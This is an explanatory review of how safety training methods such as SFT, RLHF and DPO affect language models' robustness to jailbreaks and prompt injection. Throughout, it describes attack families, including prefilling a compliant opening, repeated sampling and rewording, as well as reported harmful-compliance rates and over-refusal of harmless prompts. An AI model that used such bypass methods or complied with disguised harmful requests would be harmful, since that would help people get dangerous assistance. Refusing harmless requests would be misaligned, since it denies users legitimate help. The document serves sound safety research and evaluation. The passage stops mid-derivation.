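# Which alignment training methods make language models robust to adversarial prompts

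## Adversarial prompts, safety training and how robustness is measured

Developers train large language models, which are computer programs that produce text in reply to text, to refuse requests for harmful help, such as with making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. An adversarial prompt is an input written by a person or found by automated search to make a model give such help anyway. Robustness is the extent to which the model still refuses when given these inputs. Developers have several methods for improving robustness, but the published evidence on them is hard to compare because research groups use different attacks, put different amounts of effort into them and define success differently.

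### How a language model writes, and what training changes

A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it processes all the text so far, including its own partial answer, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on the next. The opening words of an answer especially influence the rest, since every later token depends on them.

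In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. It can then continue nearly any kind of document, including harmful ones, and has no settled tendency to refuse. Teaching it to follow instructions does not give it that tendency. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) tested an early model that the French company Mistral had deliberately left unmoderated, and found that it complied with even the most unsafe requests.

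Safety training is any training after pretraining that aims to stop a model from giving harmful help. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, including refusals. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then trains the language model to score well under it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, points out that RLHF and DPO both optimise a proxy for good behaviour, and that a model can improve on the proxy without behaving better.

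Other methods aim at robustness more directly. Adversarial training searches for attacks against the model and trains the model to withstand them. Searching through text is slow, so some versions use a continuous attack, which alters the model's internal numbers instead of the text. Representation-level training changes representations, the patterns of internal activity by which a model encodes what it reads and writes. One such method, circuit breakers, scrambles the representations that form while the model produces harmful text. Developers can also train a model to write out reasoning about whether a request is safe before it answers.

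All of these methods change the model, but companies also place filters around it to check incoming prompts and outgoing answers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) classes filters as system-level defences and describes them as the most widely used defence in production. A test on a finished product therefore measures the training and the filters together.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and families of attack

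In a jailbreak, a user gets harmful help that the model would normally refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Someone else plants an instruction in a document or tool result, and the model follows it. The instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as sending a file, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not help. How often injections succeed also varies widely by setting. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), injections against undefended agents (models that act through software tools) succeeded 58% of the time in a chat application, 19% in a banking application and never in an office workspace.

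Jailbreaks fall into several overlapping families. In optimisation attacks, an algorithm adjusts a string of characters step by step to make a harmful answer more probable. This often requires access to the model's internals, and the resulting text can look like gibberish. In rewriting attacks, another language model revises the request based on the target's replies. In repeated sampling, the attacker submits the same request many times, either unchanged or with small random changes. In natural rewording, the attacker puts the request into different but fluent language. In multi-turn attacks, the attacker works towards the harmful request over a long conversation. In prefilling attacks, the attacker uses an interface that lets users write the first words of the answer, and the model continues from there.

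Attacks that optimise text require most of their effort to find the prompt, while repeated sampling requires almost no search but a great many answers. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit with twelve attacks, counts queries, elapsed time and computing operations, and measures the effort of finding a prompt separately from that of sampling answers to it.

### The test sets

A robustness test starts from a list of harmful requests. HarmBench has 510, of which 400 are text only and 110 come with an image, and they range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to copyright violation. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, it pairs a request to plan a fake charity with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty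 Jailbreaks*, found that older lists contained near-duplicates, unanswerable questions and questions that models answer without any jailbreak. For their StrongREJECT test set, they chose 313 requests with checkable factual answers.

A model that refused everything would pass all of these tests but, as Röttger and colleagues observe, be completely useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. XSTest contains 250 safe questions worded like dangerous ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts that expose models which comply with anything. By 2024 leading models answered nearly all the safe questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built a much larger test, *OR-Bench*. It has 80,000 harmless prompts, which a language model produced by rewriting harmful ones, a hard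 subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts as a check. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89).

### Attack success rate and the judge

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer that a judge scores as harmful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the denominator normally counts requests, not attempts. An attack that fails 99 times on a request and succeeds once can therefore still score 100% on it.

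The judge is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a successful attack. Early studies used phrase matching, which scored any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. On 300 labelled answers, Chao and colleagues found that phrase matching agreed with human experts 56% of the time, compared with 90.7% for a language model with suitable instructions. The choice of judge can decide a study's result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried a translation attack with 50 requests on three small open models. Phrase matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following StrongREJECT's scoring rules gave 2.7%. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

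StrongREJECT's rules try to measure useful help:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, as does a compliant answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust such judges. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them on the same 400 human-labelled answers and measured an accuracy of 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench's classifier. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four common judges against 6,642 human-checked labels from several attacks and models, and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. Its sample may explain part of the gap, because it included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful and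 so left out plain refusals, which are easy to score. Mu's second set also excluded refusals, and StrongREJECT still reached 93.0% there, but all of those answers came from a single model. The harder conditions in *A Coin Flip for Safety* are closer to those in which researchers compare defences.

Judge errors can also create a difference between two models where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

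measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured success rates can still differ. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 60%. If it catches 76% of the second model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, the measured rate is 46%.

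### Many tries at one request

An attacker's chance of getting a harmful answer from the same model rises with the number of tries. If an attack on a request succeeds 1% of the time per try, 256 independent tries all fail with probability 0.99^256, or about 0.08, so the attacker has about a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. For K independent tries that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

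Chouldechova and colleagues show that unequal numbers of tries can distort published comparisons. A 2023 study reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but the first had 392 tries at each request and the second had one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Repeated tries can also work when the harmful request is not disguised. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and got no harmful answers when they tried each request once. With 100 tries per request at an ordinary temperature, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 50% of the requests under StrongREJECT's rules, and to about 42% by the researchers' own informal reading.

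The formula applies to a single request with a fixed chance of success, not to an average over a test set. If a tenth of the requests succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do, the average is again 1% per try, but repeated tries can never break more than a tenth of the requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for this by fitting a distribution of success probabilities across requests. In their model, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries shrinks roughly as N^(−α), where α depends on the attack, the target and the judge. At α = 0.4, doubling the number of tries cuts the unbroken share by about a quarter. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

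Because α differs between attacks, which attack works best can depend on the number of tries. Feng and colleagues found that, against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, small random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated attack on a single try but better with 15 tries. Real tries are also not always independent. Near-identical prompts may fail together, and an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

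False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has about a 92% chance of reporting at least one successful attack among 256 harmless answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined an attack that draws up to 10,000 samples per request and found that the attack benefited disproportionately from such errors.

### Many attacks, and attacks that adapt

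An attacker can also switch methods. Best-of-all attack success is the share of harmful requests on which at least one of the attacks tried succeeds. Suppose three attacks each break 30 of 100 requests. Best-of-all success is 30% if they all break the same requests, 90% if no request is broken by more than one attack, and about 66% (1 − 0.7³) if the attacks succeed independently of one another. The average over attacks is 30% in every case, so the average alone doesn't show how much an attacker gains by trying all three. Calculating best-of-all success requires a record of which requests each attack broke.

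Any fixed list of attacks also leaves out adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Chao and colleagues note that attacks carried over from undefended models can give only a lower bound on the worst case, and the worst case can be far above that bound. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) re-examined 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

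Adapting an attack to a defence does not always make it more successful. The 2026 prompt-injection study tested Progent, a defence that works outside the model, and found that the standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and an adaptive one 2.6%. That result covers a single hand-written adaptive template, so a better one might succeed more often. The defence also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed in the chat application from 47.5% to 20.8%.

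Ulurmak and Kurban list six things that researchers must specify for a safety test's result to be interpretable: what counts as harmful, what access the attacker has, how many attempts the attacker gets and when they stop, how the judge scores answers, how much the defence impairs harmless use, and which model version and settings were used. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of an answer can also shift phrase-matching results by up to 30%. A reported attack success rate of 2% may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack that stopped after one try.

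## The case for ordinary safety training: supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO

Developers use supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO to teach a model most of what it learns after pretraining, from solving equations to keeping answers short. The case for also using them for robustness is that a model learns what its examples and preferences cover. On this view, jailbreaks succeed mainly because older safety data contained few disguised requests. The remedy is to train the model on good answers to harmful requests in many disguises and to harmless requests that look just as suspicious. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced a large open dataset of this kind, concluded that simple supervised fine-tuning on high-quality data can already make a model much safer.

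How far this works depends on the data and on the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible.

### What each loss rewards

SFT takes a prompt x and an example answer y of T tokens, y₁ to y_T, and minimises

L_SFT = −Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t), summed over t = 1 to T

θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability the model assigns to the example's next token, given the prompt and the example's earlier tokens. The loss falls as the example answer becomes more probable. If the model assigns a refusal a probability of 1%, the loss on it is about 4.6, and at 90% it is about 0.1.

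SFT does not penalize harmful answers directly, and makes them less likely only because probabilities must sum to one. During training, the model also predicts each token from correct earlier tokens only, so it gets little practice at recovering once it has begun a bad answer.

The first step of RLHF is to fit the reward model r by minimising

L_RM = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The preferred answer is y_w ("winner") and the rejected one is y_l ("loser"). The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference in scores into a probability that people prefer y_w. In the second step, the language model writes its own answers to training prompts, and training adjusts it to maximise

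average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model as it was before this step, usually the result of SFT. The KL divergence is the average of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over the answers that the trained model writes, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises it. Raising the share of refusals on a prompt from 1% to 99%, for example, requires a divergence of at least 4.5 on that prompt. A weak penalty can let the divergence grow too large. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, kept it below 6 in their RLHF runs because refusals of harmless prompts rose steeply above that level.

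In RLHF, the model writes the answers it is trained on, so training can penalise the harmful answers it tends to give. This works only if the training prompts elicit those answers and the reward model gives them low scores. If no training prompt contains a disguised request, neither the reward nor the KL penalty in the objective measures how the model would respond to one.

DPO pursues the same objective in a single step. The language model that maximises the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β × log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the reward model's loss cancels the extra term and leaves

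L_DPO = −log σ(β × [log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))])

Here β controls how strongly a given difference between the two answers counts. The loss depends only on that difference, the margin, and does not constrain the probability of either answer on its own. At the start of training both ratios equal 1, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and the log-probability of the preferred answer rises by 5 while that of the rejected answer rises by 2. The bracket is now 3 and the loss has fallen to 0.55, even though the model has become about seven times as likely to give the rejected answer. The loss would have fallen to the same value if the two log-probabilities had dropped by 4 and 7.

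### How a rejected answer can become more likely

This also happens in real training runs. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out the conditions for it and named the effect gradient entanglement. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that probability fastest. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients for the preferred and the rejected answer. A DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l, and the two log-probabilities change by approximately

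Δ log π_θ(y_w | x) ≈ C × (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l)

Δ log π_θ(y_l | x) ≈ C × (g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖²)

C is a positive number that combines the step size, β and a weight that is larger when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. ‖g_w‖² and ‖g_l‖² are the squared lengths of the gradients. The inner product g_w · g_l is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions, in which case raising one answer's probability also raises the other's.

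If the inner product is smaller than both ‖g_w‖² and ‖g_l‖², the preferred answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended. If it is larger than ‖g_w‖² but smaller than ‖g_l‖², both become less likely. If it is larger than ‖g_l‖² but smaller than ‖g_w‖², both become more likely. For example, if ‖g_w‖² is 9, ‖g_l‖² is 4 and the inner product is 5, the log-probability of the preferred answer rises by 4C and that of the rejected answer by C. The margin grows by 3C, so the loss falls.

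Yuan and colleagues trained two models on pairs of summaries. The log-probabilities of both summaries in a pair tended to rise in Mistral 7B and to fall in Llama-3 8B. When both fall, the lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, which may be better or worse than either summary.

The inner product tends to grow with the number of tokens that the two answers share. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions share few tokens compared with two summaries of one text, so DPO should have less trouble with such a pair, though nobody tested this in the experiments. DPO would have more trouble with pairs in which both answers are partly harmful. Some variants of DPO guard against the problem with an extra term that keeps the preferred answer probable. Yuan and colleagues suggest rescaling the two gradients or applying the loss only to selected tokens.

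### Choosing the examples: WildJailbreak

To build WildJailbreak, the dataset in *WildTeaming at Scale*, the researchers started from 16,854 adversarial prompts that ordinary users had written to chatbots. With help from GPT-4 they found 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics in these prompts, which they grouped into 5,688 distinct tactics. Language models then rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly drawn tactics each. The finished dataset has four parts:

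- 50,050 plain harmful requests, with refusals
- 50,050 plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with helpful answers
- 82,728 adversarial harmful requests, with refusals
- 78,706 adversarial harmless requests, which look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful, with helpful answers

The harmless prompts in the training data keep the model's normal behaviour from drifting. Without them, the model could fully satisfy the training objective by refusing everything.

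The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 general examples plus 200,000 from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from each part. They first removed all refusals from the general examples, because some of those answers began by refusing and then complied anyway. They also trained versions with parts of WildJailbreak left out. The results, in per cent, were:

| Safety data added | Harmful answers to plain requests (HarmBench) | Harmful answers to older jailbreak templates | Harmful answers to WildJailbreak test attacks | Refusals of harmless WildJailbreak test prompts |
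|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 66.0 | 71.0 | 0.8 |
| Older public safety data | 66.0 | 27.3 | 67.7 | 0.4 |
| WildJailbreak, all four parts | 3.1 | 14.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Plain requests only | 1.9 | 43.7 | 57.5 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial requests only | 20.8 | 16.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7 | 36.7 | 0.2 | 54.4 |
| Adversarial harmful requests only | 32.1 | 44.3 | 1.0 | 54.8 |

Training on plain requests taught the model to refuse plain harmful requests but did little against adversarial ones. After training on adversarial requests alone, the model still gave harmful answers to 20.8% of plain harmful requests. When the training data left out harmless requests, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

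The harmless examples also seem to have improved robustness. Against the older jailbreak templates, which come from outside the dataset, the model trained on adversarial harmful requests alone gave harmful answers 44.3% of the time, compared with 16.0% when training also included their harmless counterparts. This may be because a model that sees only disguised harmful requests can learn to refuse the style of the disguise, and then fail when the style changes. If it also sees harmless requests in the same style, it has to attend to what the user is asking for. However, leaving out the harmless examples probably also reduced the amount of training data, which could explain part of the difference.

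Training on the older public data gave worse results on plain HarmBench requests than using no safety data. Most of the older data came from preference datasets built for RLHF, in which the preferred answer only has to be better than the rejected one. *WildTeaming at Scale* gives this as the likely cause, because SFT trains the model to imitate every preferred answer. The data also included examples of the older jailbreak templates, which may explain why it helped more against those.

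More safety data helped, up to a point well beyond the amounts used in earlier studies. The researchers scored the model by averaging the share of harmful requests it handled safely and the share of harmless ones it answered. Adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones improved this score considerably, but the model needed up to 60,000 safety examples to exceed 95%. Training on the full dataset did little harm to general ability. The win rate on one instruction-following test fell from 75.9% to 74.6%, and the score on a conversation test rose from 5.84 to 6.29.

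These numbers support the claim about data, but the best one was also the easiest to achieve. The full model failed on only 1.7% of the WildJailbreak test attacks, which the researchers produced by the same process as the training attacks. On the older templates, it failed 14.0% of the time. The researchers also fixed all of these test prompts in advance instead of searching for prompts that would break the trained model.

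### One model after each stage of training

The Allen Institute for AI used 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, which it had helped to create, to train a family of open models on top of Meta's Llama 3.1 (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024, *Tülu 3*). It released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each of three stages. The first two were SFT and a version of DPO that adjusts for the length of answers. The third was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which differs from RLHF because it gives a reward only when a program can confirm that an answer is correct, for example in mathematics. This stage included no reward for safety.

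The 8-billion-parameter model refused 98.4% of HarmBench's requests after SFT, 94.4% after DPO and 94.7% after the final stage. Its WildJailbreak score fell from 86.7% to 81.1% and then to 78.8%. Between SFT and the final stage, its score on XSTest, which also checks for over-refusal, rose from 90.4% to 93.3%. Its average over all six safety tests fell by 7.6 points. Given the changes on these three tests, scores on the other three must have fallen by an average of about 12 points.

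OLMo 3, a newer family of open models from the same institute, has an Instruct branch, which answers directly, and a Think branch, which writes out its reasoning first. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the developers' own safety scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) independently audits the 7B checkpoints with two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate.

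| Model and measure (%) | Safer if | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, safety average | higher | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B, safety average | higher | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B, safety average | higher | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, developers' safety average | higher | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, developers' safety average | higher | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
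| OLMo 3 7B Think, developers' safety average | higher | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench | lower | 3.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, unsafe answers on AILuminate | lower | 4.8 | 8.9 | 9.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think, unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench | lower | 8.9 | 12.2 | 7.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think, unsafe answers on AILuminate | lower | 13.8 | 18.2 | 15.3 |

In the audit, DPO raised the unsafe rate of both the Instruct and Think models on both SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. After reinforcement learning, the Instruct model's unsafe rate was still above its SFT level on both test sets, while the Think model's ended slightly below its SFT level on SORRY-Bench. Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. On SORRY-Bench, the Instruct model gave about 13 unsafe answers out of 436 after SFT and 23 after DPO. Its increase on AILuminate, from about 58 to 107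 out of 1,200, is less likely to be due to chance.

The developers' own average for the Think model instead improves at every stage. They used different prompts and a different scoring method, so both results can be correct.

The checkpoints don't establish that SFT is the better objective for safety or that DPO undoes its gains. DPO started from the SFT model in every case, so no checkpoint shows what DPO would have done in place of SFT. When a model already refuses 98% of harmful requests, its refusal rate also has far more room to fall than to rise.

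The SFT and DPO data also had different purposes. Safety prompts made up a larger share of the DPO data than of the SFT data, at about 15% versus 12% for Tülu 3 and about 6% versus 4% for OLMo 3 7B Think, so a shortage of them is not the explanation. The preference pairs are a more likely cause. Ettinger and colleagues used DPO mainly to improve reasoning. For the Think model, they took every preferred answer from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and every rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B. This ranks answers by the ability of the model that wrote them. If the large model complied with a harmful request and the small one gave a confused reply, DPO would train the Think model to comply.

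The pairs served their main purpose. When Ettinger and colleagues continued SFT on the preferred answers alone, a development model's average on reasoning and knowledge tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the same answers, paired with the weaker ones, raised it to 72.9 instead. A model can therefore learn things from preference pairs that it doesn't learn by imitating the preferred answers, which is the best argument for adding preferences to SFT. Whether this improves safety depends on how the two answers in each pair differ.

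The training task can matter a lot even when the method stays the same. OLMo 3 also includes a set of 7B models for which the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model, using a different kind of task for each version. In the audit by Latif and colleagues, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench requests. The rate was 10.3% for the version trained to follow precise instructions and 55.7% for the version trained on a general mix.

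Finally, the OLMo 3 audit used plain harmful requests, and refusing these is a poor guide to robustness. Latif and colleagues also reworded SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles for 17 other model configurations. By SORRY-Bench's own judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary post-training, complied with 13.1% of the original requests, slightly less than the 17.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the style that worked best against each model, Qwen complied with 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.5 with 26.1%. Latif and colleagues did not include OLMo 3 in this test, so the effect of rewording on its three checkpoints is unknown.

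### Comparisons on the same data

*WildTeaming at Scale* left open the question of how SFT, DPO and PPO compare. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the algorithm developers have traditionally used for the second step of RLHF. Tülu 3 does not answer that question, because Lambert and colleagues chose DPO over PPO for its simplicity and lower cost.

Janiak and colleagues come closer. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, on general instructions. They then trained separate models from that checkpoint with PPO, DPO and two relatives of DPO, KTO and ORPO, all on the same mixture of about 9,700 general and 10,800 safety prompts. KTO learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. They tested all the models on two sets of harmful prompts from outside the training data. The table gives the percentage of prompts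 that each model answered harmfully at a low temperature.

| Training | BeaverTails (700 prompts) | DataAdvisor (1,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions only | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| DPO | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| PPO | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| KTO | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| ORPO | 39.0 | 50.1 |

At this setting, no model refused more than 2.2% of harmless prompts on any of the test sets. This is strong evidence that preference training can teach models to refuse harmful prompts they haven't seen before. DPO did not undermine safety here because the researchers chose safety pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

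They also used PPO's reward model without further training the language model, by sampling 16 answers from the SFT model and keeping the one with the highest score. At a temperature of 1, this reduced harmful answers on DataAdvisor from 91.3% to 73.9%, while training with the same reward model through PPO reduced them to 2.0%.

The SFT row doesn't show how SFT compares with DPO, because that model was trained without safety data. The ORPO model was trained with it, and Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in ORPO's loss may explain its weak results, but ORPO differs from DPO in other ways too. None of the prompts were jailbreaks. A fair test would train copies of the same checkpoint with each method, using the same preference pairs for DPO and PPO and only the safe answers from those pairs for SFT, and then attack all the copies in the same way.

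Safety gains from reinforcement learning don't always carry over so well to new situations. Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, with GRPO, an algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. A language model graded the answers for safety and helpfulness to produce the reward. Each training prompt included an added instruction to refuse harmful requests. The model earned high rewards with this instruction, but on new prompts without it, the unsafe rate was 15.2%, almost unchanged from 15.4% before training. This result comes from a single training run, but it is consistent with the objective, which rewards good answers only in situations that appear in training.

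Further training can also weaken refusals that a model has already learned, even when the new data are harmless. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safety-trained models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity under six objectives: SFT, DPO, ORPO, SFT with a KL penalty, SFT with labels that mark answers as safe or unsafe, and inoculation prompting, in which some training prompts explicitly ask for bad behaviour. After each run, they measured the attack success rate of five fixed jailbreaks on the StrongREJECT requests.

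The training objectives gave similar results with 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training. With 200,000 to 400,000 tokens of mathematics, vulnerability rose fastest under SFT and DPO in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the main test model. At 800,000 tokens, the model trained with ORPO had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the mathematics problems, while the model trained with inoculation prompting had an attack success rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the choice of objective becomes one of the main influences on robustness as training continues.

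The averages over all amounts of training support a weaker conclusion, because only ORPO's advantage in mathematics is clear. For models trained on mathematics, the average attack success rate was 8.5% under SFT, 9.1% under DPO and 6.8% under ORPO, but 11.5% with the KL penalty, which is supposed to protect earlier behaviour. For the other three subjects, all six objectives were between 10.8% and 12.4%, with margins of error of nearly two points. These averages include short runs, so they could hide a difference that appears only in long ones.

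Vennemeyer and colleagues also gave the objectives somewhat different information. They included unsafe answers among the rejected ones for DPO and ORPO, while plain SFT had no safety signal. DPO still did no better than SFT on average in mathematics. The paper's DPO formula leaves out the reference model, so this result may not hold for standard DPO. All the runs used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and training every parameter could change the ranking.

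## The case that safety training must reach past the first words of an answer

A model can refuse almost every harmful request in a test even if safety training has changed little more than how its answers begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They argue that such a model has learned to open with a phrase like "I cannot", and that the rest of the refusal follows from the opening. An attack that starts the answer with compliance therefore gets past most of what the model has learned. They propose training models in recovery, which means returning to a refusal after such a start.

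### The evidence that refusals depend on their opening words

Qi and colleagues studied Meta's Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, each of which came in a base version, with pretraining only, and a safety-trained chat version. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests, the Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

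The researchers then gave the base models the opening words of refusals and let them write the rest. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Opening supplied | Llama 2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

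Without a supplied opening, the chat versions gave harmful answers to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. Supplying the first five words of a refusal brought the base models close to that level, because pretraining had already taught them how refusals continue. Safety training can therefore do well on ordinary tests by changing only the opening of a model's answers.

To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers to the same requests from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. At each position k in an answer y to a request x, they computed

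KL_k = KL(π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k))

Both models are given the same request and the same first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and the divergence measures how differently they predict the next token. The divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to the base model's.

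Some of this decline may have little to do with safety, since chat models also learn how to begin ordinary answers. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens that were more probable under a base model than under its chat version. The count fell from about 45 to 35 over the course of harmful answers, but it also fell from about 30 to 25 in harmless ones.

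A more direct test is to supply the start of a harmful answer. The Llama chat model almost never gave a harmful answer with no supplied text, but it did so 42.1% of the time with 5 harmful tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. This result also helps explain other attacks. Optimisation attacks usually search for text that makes a compliant opening more probable, and repeated sampling gives the model many chances to begin with something other than a refusal. However, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) caution in the published version of the paper that shallow alignment does not explain every vulnerability.

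The opening words also matter when someone retrains a model to remove its refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. The largest changes were in its predictions for the first few tokens. When they added a penalty that mainly discouraged changes to its predictions for the first five tokens, full fine-tuning on such examples produced a rate of 4.6% instead of 88.9%. This result is stronger evidence than the divergence measurements because it shows the effect of changing the training.

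### Young's explanation: no gradient once harm is decided

Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why safety training reaches only the first words of an answer. People who write examples for SFT rarely write answers that begin to comply and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal hardly ever writes a compliant opening, so the reward seldom penalises what would follow one.

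Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. It concerns training that minimises

λ × average harm + KL(P_θ ‖ P_base)

Here P_θ is the model in training, P_base is its starting point, and λ is the weight on harm. Each complete answer has a harm score between 0 and 1.

Let h_t be the expected harm score of the finished answer given its first t tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might continue. This running forecast starts at the average harm for the request and ends at the actual score of the answer. Each token changes the forecast by Δ_t = h_t − h_(t−1), and these changes average zero because the earlier forecast already includes any predictable change. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

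Young then derives the gradient of the average harm:

∇_θ E[Harm] = Σ_t E[Cov(h_t, ∇_θ log P_θ(y_t | y_<t))]

The second quantity inside the covariance is the score function, the gradient of the log-probability of token y_t. Position t contributes to training only if the choice of token there affects the forecast. Earlier changes in the forecast are already fixed when the model chooses y_t, and later changes average to zero, so neither adds to that position's gradient.

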